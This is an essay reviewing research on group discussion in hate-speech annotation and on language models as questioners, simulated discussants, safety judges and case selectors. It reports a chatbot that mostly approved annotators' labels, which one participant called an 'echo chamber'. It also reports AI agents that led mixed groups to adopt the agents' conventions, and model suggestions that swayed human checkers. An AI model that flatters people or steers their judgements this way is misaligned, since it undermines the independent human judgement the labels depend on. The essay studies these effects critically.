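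The advantage depended on combining several groups. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so one group's error could still cancel out another's. A single group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of five separate first answers. This matters for annotation because a team usually asks only one group to discuss each item.

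Contested labels may be especially vulnerable to conformity. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* examines groups of five who discussed the prices of unfamiliar paintings, and links herding to wider differences in their initial opinions. Opinions differ most on disputed posts. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding is stronger on questions without a correct answer, but didn't test this.

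### Moving to extremes

Sunstein describes group polarization, in which discussion moves people further in the direction they already leaned. For example, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after talking to each other. If people only conformed, the group would end up near its starting average.

Sunstein gives two main explanations. People want others to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they hear where everyone else stands. They also hear a one-sided set of arguments. If five annotators all lean slightly towards "harmful", most of the reasons they offer will support that label, and each person will probably hear a few they hadn't thought of.

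Some positions are also easier to argue for. In a jury study that Sunstein worked on, discussion raised nearly every punitive award above the middle juror's original figure. "We need to send a powerful signal" was apparently more persuasive than a plea for moderation. Discussion may bias labels for harm in a similar way, since saying that a joke could hurt someone is more comfortable than defending it in front of a person it targets. This could be one reason the annotators in Rizvi's autism project judged some sentences more severely as a group.

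Mixed groups can avoid polarization. Sunstein cites an experiment with groups of six, with three members from each side of a question, in which discussion moved members towards the middle. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar public questions, such as capital punishment. A mixed group of annotators may therefore agree more easily on what a coded insult means than on how much offence a platform should tolerate.

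The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which randomly chosen members of the public read balanced briefings, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls in *Deliberative Distortions?*, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4% of cases, and the average shift was slightly towards the middle. In slightly less than half of cases, groups moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members.

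Luskin and colleagues attribute these results partly to the rules. Organisers assign people to groups at random, discourage shows of hands and collect final opinions in private questionnaires. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision. An annotation group that must agree on one label lacks that last protection. But the 21 polls shared most of these features, so the study can't show which mattered.

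Good discussion rules may help even when everyone starts on the same side. In an experiment by Gronlund, Herne and Setala, some groups contained only people who wanted less immigration. Under rules meant to encourage careful deliberation, these people became more tolerant instead of more hostile.

### Agreement that other people can't reproduce

A team that discusses every post until nobody objects can report 100% agreement, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone else could use the team's label scheme.

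The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, describes reliability as the ability to rely on data that people have coded according to agreed instructions. Researchers usually test this by checking whether people who work separately from the same instructions produce the same labels. If annotators talk first, they may agree because the rules are clear, because one of them explained an unwritten rule, or because they want to finish, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the scheme is reusable. Rizvi's annotators, for instance, relied on a shared view of the word "atypical" that their written definitions didn't contain.

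Many qualitative researchers, who interpret material such as interviews, would reply that this test doesn't suit their work. The meaning of a remark often depends on the rest of the conversation, and one reader may notice something that the others missed. Researchers who use a procedure called negotiated agreement interpret passages separately, then compare their readings and discuss the differences until they agree on a reading. Similarly, in *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making*, a study of an annotation project in Bangladesh, Rifat, Safir and colleagues debated their material for several rounds before agreeing on three themes. Readers can check those themes against the quotations, and nobody has to apply them to thousands of new interviews.

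This is a good defence of negotiated agreement as a way to interpret a text. But when a label scheme is used for training data, new annotators may need to apply it to extend the dataset, and developers need to know what the labels mean.

A team can use discussion and still collect independent labels by bringing in a second group. The first group discusses examples and writes down its rules. Five new annotators, who know only the written rules, then label perhaps 200 posts separately. If they often disagree with each other, the rules are unclear or leave too much to personal judgement. If they agree with each other but not with the first group, the first group probably relied on something it never wrote down.

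Halpin points out in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* that people may fill gaps in a vague definition from their own background. Two groups of graduates from the same city could agree closely because their backgrounds are similar, even if the definition is vague, so the second group should include people with different experience.

### Pay and rank

Annotators may also agree because they are all guessing what the client wants, a habit that Munir and colleagues link to the fear of losing pay. Suppose a company pays 10 cents for each label that matches its own answer and nothing for other labels. A worker finds the post about the Roma family and the shed harmful, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the company's answer is "not harmful". An honest label earns the worker 3 cents on average, while a guess at the company's answer earns 7.

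Discussion can make it easier for annotators to guess which answer a manager prefers. If the manager joins the meeting, annotators can infer the preferred answer from a question or a raised eyebrow. They may then give reasons for it that sound like their own.

Rank can have a similar effect without any threat to pay. Rifat and colleagues studied a project that produced a dataset of faith-based communal violence, using YouTube comments from Bangladesh and West Bengal, India. Two final-year computer science students led the project under a thesis supervisor and later an overseas academic, and recruited four annotators from their department. The team of six had three Hindus and three Muslims.

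The leaders found the videos by looking for incidents of religious and social conflict, but they did not make "faith" a category. They adapted four of their five categories from a 1990 paper on cultural violence by the peace researcher Johan Galtung and drew the fifth from their own analysis of the comments. They were unsure how to justify a faith category from either source, and they often hesitated to question senior academics.

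The annotators rated each comment from 0 (peaceful) to 4 (a call to kill or attack) without seeing which video it came from. They had no clear rule for comments such as "May Allah destroy them", which might be a curse, a prayer or a threat. One annotator looked up unfamiliar Islamic terms on one or two websites. The team consulted no Hindu or Muslim scholars because the leaders considered it unnecessary.

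Annotators disagreed on more than 1,200 of the 6,046 comments. The leaders settled these labels, following the majority where they could, and one of them acted as the "expert" when the split was wide. The leaders' reading therefore prevailed on the hardest comments. Galtung's framework had already limited what anyone could record.

Muslim annotators unexpectedly rated some comments against Hindus as more violent than Hindu annotators did. Rifat and colleagues suspect that the Muslim annotators were overcompensating to be fair. Discussion might have revealed this, but Hindu annotators might also have found it awkward to tell a Muslim colleague that a comment wasn't so bad.

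The annotators in this case worked separately and kept their answers from each other, so it isn't evidence that discussion distorts labels. It shows that hierarchy can shape a dataset even when annotators don't meet. The study covers one small student project and didn't compare methods, so it can't show that a faith category would have improved the labels. But it suggests that a meeting run by the same two leaders would have helped little unless the annotators could change the categories.

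### Who speaks for a community?

Members of the affected community may disagree with each other, so inviting them solves only part of the problem. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group also use for solidarity or pride. Twenty-one annotators labelled posts containing an anti-gay slur, a slur for women or the n-word, with 100 posts for each slur. Each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word.

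The researchers asked whether the use was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech. Annotators answered the second question twice, first imagining that the post's author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | Anti-gay slur | Slur for women | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
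| Report it if the author is a group member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post used the slur to refer to women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven annotators suggested that personal history mattered too.

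The exact figures are uncertain because only six to nine people labelled each set, and they had no training. The value of −0.06 may also partly reflect how alpha behaves when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for people who work in AI and don't claim that their annotators are representative. A small sample is still enough to show that a community has more than one view, though it can't show how common each view is.

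Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of a community isn't enough to produce a reliable gold standard. A simple calculation supports this conclusion. If 60% of a community want a post removed and a company picks three members at random to judge it, about 35% of such panels will have a majority for keeping it. If one of those panels then discusses the post until everyone agrees, the company may record a unanimous decision that most of the community would reject.

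A few participants can still contribute knowledge that the rest of the team lacks. Some annotators in this study pointed out that the anti-gay slur also means a cigarette in Britain and Australia, which one person is enough to establish. But finding out whether gay people in general want a platform to allow the word would take a much larger survey.

### The burden of violent material

The people who understand abuse best may also find it the most distressing to read. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work with languages such as Tamil and Swahili. A Tamil researcher described comments such as "you are my sweetheart", which look innocent to many annotators but which survivors of harassment recognised as part of the abuse that Indian women face online.

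In the communal violence project, annotators said hatred directed at their religion had harmed their wellbeing. A Hindu annotator who recognised the incident behind one comment said, "I felt horrible." The experts Shahid and colleagues interviewed often relied on undergraduates to label hate speech and couldn't offer them mental health support. Some community members were unpaid, so the researchers felt unable to hurry them.

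Discussion could add to this burden. An annotator working alone can label a slur and move on, but in a meeting they may have to explain why it hurts to someone who doubts it. But colleagues might also comfort them. None of these studies compared annotators' distress with and without discussion, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping the number of examples discussed small and letting people skip a post or leave without losing pay. Chance and colleagues gave annotators about two weeks, encouraged breaks and let them withdraw at any time. One annotator didn't feel comfortable labelling posts that also contained slurs against other groups. Organisers should treat such a refusal as a reasonable answer, not missing work.

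### Should some disputes stay open?

A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that people hold values which no reasoning can fully reconcile, so every consensus excludes somebody, and calling it rational hides the power behind it. Mouffe wants democracies to keep such conflicts open, with opponents treating each other as adversaries who have a right to fight for their views, rather than as enemies to destroy.

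If a workshop adopts a rule that sly jokes about ethnic groups are harmful, a developer may treat the resulting label as a fact about the joke, even though the rule doesn't show that people who would tolerate such jokes are mistaken.

A platform still has to act, and leaving a post up while the argument continues is also a decision that favours one side. Mouffe's argument is compatible with making decisions, as long as nobody presents them as neutral or final. A tactical consensus partly meets this condition because it applies only to a stated purpose.

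Unlike voters who lose an election, people who lose an argument about a label usually have no second chance. A company could give them one by publishing their objections and setting a date to reconsider the labelling rule. This would be worthwhile for disputes about values, but there is no reason to keep a dispute open if it arose only because one annotator didn't know a stereotype.

### Safeguards

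Annotators should give their first answers and reasons before they see anyone else's. This prevents the first person to speak from influencing everyone else's first answers, and lets the team see later who changed their mind.

Anonymity protects people from pressure by managers and confident colleagues. In the Delphi method, which researchers have used since the 1960s, people first write down their judgements and reasons separately. A moderator then circulates these without names and lets people revise their answers over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied in two.

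Anonymity can backfire if organisers emphasise group identity. Sunstein describes an experiment in which some people worked at computers in separate rooms and polarised least when the instructions treated them as individuals, and most when the instructions treated them as group members. An organiser could therefore use pseudonyms but avoid reminding people that they are there "as women" or "as Muslims". Participants can still mention their background when it helps explain a post.

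Letting annotators leave a case unresolved, as Schaekermann and colleagues did in their 2018 experiment, protects against forced agreement. Annotators should earn as much for this choice as for any other answer, or they will have a reason to avoid it.

Having several groups discuss each post protects the label against one group's unusual membership or one persuasive speaker, but it is expensive. Three groups of five people who each discuss a post for five minutes use 75 minutes of paid time, compared with two and a half minutes for five people who label it quickly and separately. A team might use several groups only for posts that represent a common type of dispute, such as those that hint at a prejudice.

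Finally, a full record shows how the group reached the agreed label. Here is an imaginary record for the shed post, with letters in place of the annotators' names.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post | "A Roma family has moved in next door. Time to buy a better lock for the shed." |
| Question | Does it attack or demean people because of their ethnicity? (Scheme version 2) |
| First answers, given privately | Harmful: A, B. Not harmful: C, D, E. |
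| First reasons | A and B: the joke relies on the idea that Roma people steal. C: it is about moving house. D: a hint is not an attack. E: none given. |
| Discussion | Written chat under pseudonyms, 5 minutes. A explained the stereotype. |
| Final answers, given privately | Harmful: A, B, C, E. Not harmful: D. Unresolved: nobody. |
| Reasons for changes | C had not known the stereotype. E had read the post too quickly. |
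| Dissent | D recognises the prejudice but thinks the rule covers only open attacks. |
| Other groups | Group 2: three harmful, two not harmful. Group 3: unresolved. |
| Decision | Hide the post in the children's app. The policy manager decided this. |
| Review | Reconsider when the scheme has a rule about hints. |

A developer can use this record to calculate a soft label from the answers given before or after the discussion. C's and E's reasons for changing their answers make it less likely that they merely gave in. Across many posts, the team can also check whether people who start in the minority usually switch to the majority's answer, and whether they give a reason when they do.

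Detailed reasons can reveal who wrote them, especially in a small community. The team should ask annotators what it may publish and keep the list that links letters to names away from whoever decides their pay.

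## Can language models take part, and does that cut the cost?

Discussion is expensive because several people have to work on the same item, usually at the same time. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, point out that participants in Schaekermann and colleagues' 2018 experiment spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that is up to $6 per person for each item, or $18 for a group of three. Three people who each spent a minute labelling the item separately would cost 75 cents in total.

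The $18 is an upper bound because participants worked for only about an hour of that time and spent the rest waiting between stages. If a company paid only for working time, the group would cost $4.50 per item, which is still six times the price of separate labels. Waiting also leads people to drop out, and dropouts made about a quarter of the groups in that experiment unusable.

### Questioning one annotator at a time

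Khadar and colleagues tried to remove the waiting by replacing the other people in the discussion with a chatbot that asks Socratic questions. An annotator labels a text alone and then explains the label in a chat. The chatbot asks which words support the label, how they support it, and whether anything in the text points the other way. It encourages the annotator to confirm the label if the reasoning seems sound, and asks for a revised label if not. It is supposed to stay neutral, leave the choice of label to the annotator and use no knowledge from outside the text.

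The researchers reused the two tasks from the 2018 experiment, one about where people had lived or died and the other about sarcasm in reviews. Each of 133 American crowd workers labelled one text for each task, sent the chatbot at least two replies about each text, and could then change their labels.

| | Questioned by the chatbot | Discussed with people (2018 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences: correct before | 53.52% | 47.16% |
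| Sentences: correct after | 64.79% | 48.86% |
| Sentences: labels changed | 23.85% | 7.63% |
| Sarcasm: labels changed | 6.15% | 11.44% |
| Both tasks: "very sure" before | 57.52% | 65.72% |
| Both tasks: "very sure" after | 85.34% | 66.39% |

The difference in changed sarcasm labels could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

The accuracy figures cover 21 sentences with a known answer, for which the chatbot group supplied only 71 labels. The rise from 53.52% to 64.79% is therefore an increase from 38 correct labels to 46. Workers wrongly said that a sentence expressed the relation 25 times before the chats and 16 times afterwards, while the opposite mistake rose from 8 to 9. A chatbot that only made people more reluctant to answer "yes" could have produced the same result, and this one sometimes discouraged that answer by wrongly telling workers that a sentence must state the relation outright.

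The comparison between the chatbot and human discussion is even weaker. Khadar and colleagues took their data on human discussion from a study published seven years earlier, which used workers from a different platform. Those data included some labels that nobody had discussed because the group had largely agreed, whereas the chatbot questioned every worker about every label. That difference alone would make human discussion look less effective.

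The gain in confidence is hard to interpret. Workers may have felt surer because their reasoning had improved, or because the chatbot had agreed with them. Its most common type of message approved the worker's label, and one participant compared it to "an echo chamber".

An annotator who discusses a post only with a chatbot also doesn't hear about other people's experience. One annotator took the shed post for a remark about moving house. The chatbot could ask them why a new neighbour would call for a better lock, and that might be enough. But if the annotator has never heard the stereotype that Roma people steal, a chatbot barred from using outside knowledge can't explain it. Letting the chatbot use outside knowledge would help with this post, but the annotator would then get a model's account of the prejudice instead of a Roma person's. Khadar and colleagues recommend using discussion with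 both chatbots and people, partly because models lean towards majority views.

The chatbot also doesn't save working time. Workers spent an average of 15.4 minutes labelling and discussing two texts, or $1.93 per text at $15 an hour. Questioning three people separately would cost about $5.80, slightly more than paying a human group for its working time. The chatbot does spare a company the scheduling, the waiting and the wasted groups.

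### Simulating the whole discussion

If models could reproduce a group of experts' decisions, nobody would need to assemble the group. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two education experts who were labelling tutors' remarks in online mathematics lessons. The experts separately gave each remark one of 30 labels, such as "giving a hint", and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

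The experts had initially disagreed on 336 of 825 remarks. For each of these, the researchers set up two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and gave each copy one expert's original label. The copies then debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' agreed label in 52.1% of cases. When the researchers added a persona based on each expert's doctoral thesis, the figure was 47.6%.

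These results are poor given that the debate started with both experts' answers. A coin toss between those answers would have matched the experts' final label half the time if they always settled on one of the two, and less often if they sometimes chose a third. The researchers also counted unresolved debates as wrong, but excluding these raises the better figure only to about 59%.

Without the experts' labels, debate did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy. The model labelled all 825 remarks under each of two personas, matching the experts on 40.2% of them with one persona and 41.3% with the other. The two sets of labels differed on 110 remarks, and after debate the labels for these matched the experts' on 21.8%. Overall accuracy was 41.3%, the same as with the better persona alone.

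Newer models might do better, but a more recent test found another problem, which is that simulated groups reached full agreement more often than human ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 recorded discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The model deepseek-v4-flash played each participant, starting from that person's original answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people ended in full agreement 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

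Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "candle" to make a memorised solution less useful. In reasoning mode, nearly all the simulated groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

In a small test with 20 participants, based on a Japanese classroom discussion of AI in hiring, the error went the other way. The simulated participants stuck to their assigned opinions more than the real ones had. The test was too small to establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to subtract a fixed amount from simulated agreement, since nobody knows in advance which way the error will go for a contested label.

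Models could also join a human group as extra members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* reports experiments with mixed groups that had to settle on shared ways of describing things. The 2026 study found that a small share of AI agents adapted to human conventions and helped the group agree. With a large share, the group also agreed, but on the agents' conventions. A workshop organiser who fills empty seats with chatbots may therefore get a definition faster, but it may come from the chatbots instead of the human participants.

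### Debate as a replacement for safety raters

Some developers want models to replace the people who mark chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to three copies of a small model. One argues that an answer is unsafe, another defends it, and a third decides. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

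The debate reached a kappa of 0.73 with the human labels, while a single GPT-4o judge with no debate reached 0.76. The debate cost about 46% as much as the single judge, but both cost less than a tenth of a cent per answer. A person who takes a minute per answer costs 25 cents at the wage assumed above, so nearly all the saving comes from replacing people with models.

A kappa of 0.73 is high by the standards of the datasets described earlier, but the prompts were based on 100 plainly harmful goals. It is often easier to judge whether a chatbot gave dangerous help than whether a sly joke is harmful. Each answer also had one final human label, so the comparison can't show whether the debate would reveal cases on which people remain divided.

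### Choosing what people should discuss

He and colleagues got better results when they used models to find difficult cases and left the judgement to the experts. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 new remarks with an early version of the label scheme. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark with normalised entropy:

D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. If they split three against three, D is 1 / 2.58, or about 0.39.

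They used six different models because personas had produced little variety. Copies of one model with different personas agreed more closely (kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90) than different models with the same persona (0.48 to 0.64).

The researchers then picked 120 remarks covering a wide range of competing labels, favouring those with high disagreement. Each expert labelled 60 of them and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used these explanations to rewrite the scheme. The researchers also tried other ways of using the experts' time. To compare the resulting schemes, they had the six models apply each one to 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled.

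| How the scheme changed | Time per expert | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the early version | None | 53.4% |
| A model rewrote it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked a model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained selected remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts discussed and revised it for six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

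The experts gave their explanations after six months of discussion and drew on everything they had learned from it, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The test measured how well models could follow each scheme, and the experts' own version may have suited human readers better.

The experts worked on the selected remarks separately, so the study doesn't show what discussion would have added. It also didn't compare the selected remarks with randomly chosen ones. But the 120 explanations evidently contained something the models could not supply, since a model that rewrote the scheme without them achieved nothing.

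A team needs to find the posts that divide people, and models can help to some extent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with each other and with people mainly on texts that also divide human annotators. It attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the label schemes, not to faults in particular models.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) examined models' reasons as well as their verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak gave one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five sets of instructions, each with a different emphasis: preventing harm, considering context, following community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each version decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. They then used software to measure how similar the explanations were.

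The most interesting posts had similar explanations but different verdicts. The shed post could easily be one of them. All five versions might mention the stereotype about theft, but the one told to prevent harm might remove the post while the one told to protect free expression might keep it.

Of 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset, 127 fell into this group, and human annotators disagreed about these the most. Average disagreement was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for posts on which both the verdicts and the explanations differed. The full method correlated moderately with human disagreement (r = 0.41). It had an F1 score of 0.59 for finding the quarter of posts that divided people most, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only the split in verdicts. Flagging every post would score 0.40.

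The method is useful, but it will miss many disputes and flag some posts that nobody disputes. It also doesn't show why people disagree. In one post, the writer complained that "these people" were destroying everything, without saying who they were, and the missing context may have contributed to the disagreement as much as any difference in values. Wawer and Chudziak have not yet tested the method with real moderators.

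A team should also decide whether it wants to find comments that divide people or comments likely to lead to serious moderation mistakes. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a 2026 audit of a cheap moderation model on 142,658 comments, reports that human disagreement is almost unrelated to the risk of a serious mistake. In the audit, breaking the question into many small ones worked better for finding divisive comments, while the model's own confidence worked better for finding serious mistakes. A company that sends only divisive posts to a discussion group may therefore miss some of its most serious errors.

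Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake that they all make. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a 2026 study, compares human and model labels for hate speech in TikTok comments. Every model version it tested flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The models agreed on many of these comments, or at least erred in the same direction, so a search for disagreement could easily miss them. The Chicago project had the same problem with people, when two students both missed the meaning of a hand gesture. The remedy is to add some randomly chosen posts to those the models select.

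### Applying a scheme that people negotiated

People could instead spend their time agreeing on a label scheme and leave most of the labelling to models. An experiment by He and colleagues partly tests this, because its two experts had negotiated their final scheme over six months. The models reproduced 57.8% of the experts' labels with that scheme and 64.9% with the best rewritten version. With 30 labels to choose from, this is far better than guessing, but about a third of the labels were still wrong by the experts' standard. Even under the best scheme, the models did worst on the ten labels that had divided them most, with an F1 score of 0.57 compared with 0.73 for the ten that had divided them least.

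Models do better with fewer labels. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini matched 86.4% of human labels in a hate speech dataset. When it erred, it usually called a text hateful that people had not. It did this with 748 texts, and missed 270 that people had called hateful.

Average agreement can hide large differences between topics. In the TikTok study, agreement between people and models ranged from 37% to 96% across topics. A company that checked only the average might approve a model that handles insults well but wrongly removes much of the debate about immigration.

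Using several models doesn't restore the variety of human opinion. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models labelling posts about US elections agreed with each other more than human annotators did. Models would probably also apply a negotiated rule more consistently than a crowd would. That is an advantage if the rule is clear, but if it is unclear, their agreement may hide a gap in the rule that people would have argued about.

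No study described here tested a scheme written by the people the labels affect. The feminicide workshop's rule about machetes would be a hard test because it depends on local knowledge. Before relying on a model to apply such a rule, the team would need to compare the model's labels with those of people from that place.

### When people check a model's labels

A common compromise is to have a model suggest labels and people approve or correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much the suggestions influence the people who check them.

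Crowd workers labelled 200 quotations from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others did not.

Without suggestions from GPT-4, the workers' majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, even when workers were told that the suggestions came from AI. The number of quotations labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would change a researcher's view of why these New Yorkers got vaccinated.

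The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference.

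Some of the influence may have improved the labels, because people overlook things when they have many labels to consider. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators often missed labels that applied, and a model caught some of them. For example, annotators had overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment can't show whether annotators were usefully reminded of labels they had missed or simply deferred to the model.

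The *WhoSaidIt* team showed annotators the model's answers only after they had given their own, which preserved an independent first label for comparison. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes another remedy, in which reviewers see two conflicting model outputs and so can't simply accept one suggestion. This should encourage them to think, but they may still overlook an answer that neither model proposed.

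### What each division of labour would cost

Suppose the social network has 10,000 posts to label. The costs in the table are based on an assumed wage of $15 an hour, three people per post, one minute for each label given individually, and $4.50 in total pay per discussion. For the models, the assumed price is 0.09 cents per label, which is the price of the GPT-4o judge in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

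| Arrangement | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Three people label every post separately | $7,500 |
| Three people discuss every post | $45,000 |
| A chatbot questions three people about every post | $58,000 |
| Three people label every post, six models choose 500, and people discuss those | $9,800 |
| People discuss 500 posts and write a scheme, one model labels everything, and three people check 1,000 random posts | $3,000 |

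These figures leave out software, management, recruitment and the time needed to write the scheme, so only the large differences mean much.

For contested labels, the best-supported use of language models is choosing which cases people discuss. Several studies link disagreement between models to disagreement between people, and a poor choice of cases wastes some discussion time but doesn't put a model's judgement into the labels. Nobody has yet shown that groups produce better labels when they discuss cases chosen this way than when they discuss random ones.

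The evidence for using a chatbot to question annotators is weaker, since it rests on eight additional correct answers to questions about where people lived or died. A chatbot could still be useful for annotators who can't meet, or who would rather not explain to a sceptical colleague why something is insulting.

Having models apply a negotiated scheme costs the least, but it also lets mistakes spread furthest, because one misapplied rule can affect thousands of posts. The human check of the 1,000 random posts is therefore essential, and its cost should be included in the total. The checkers should label the posts before seeing the model's answers, and the company should look at the results separately for each topic and each group that the posts target.
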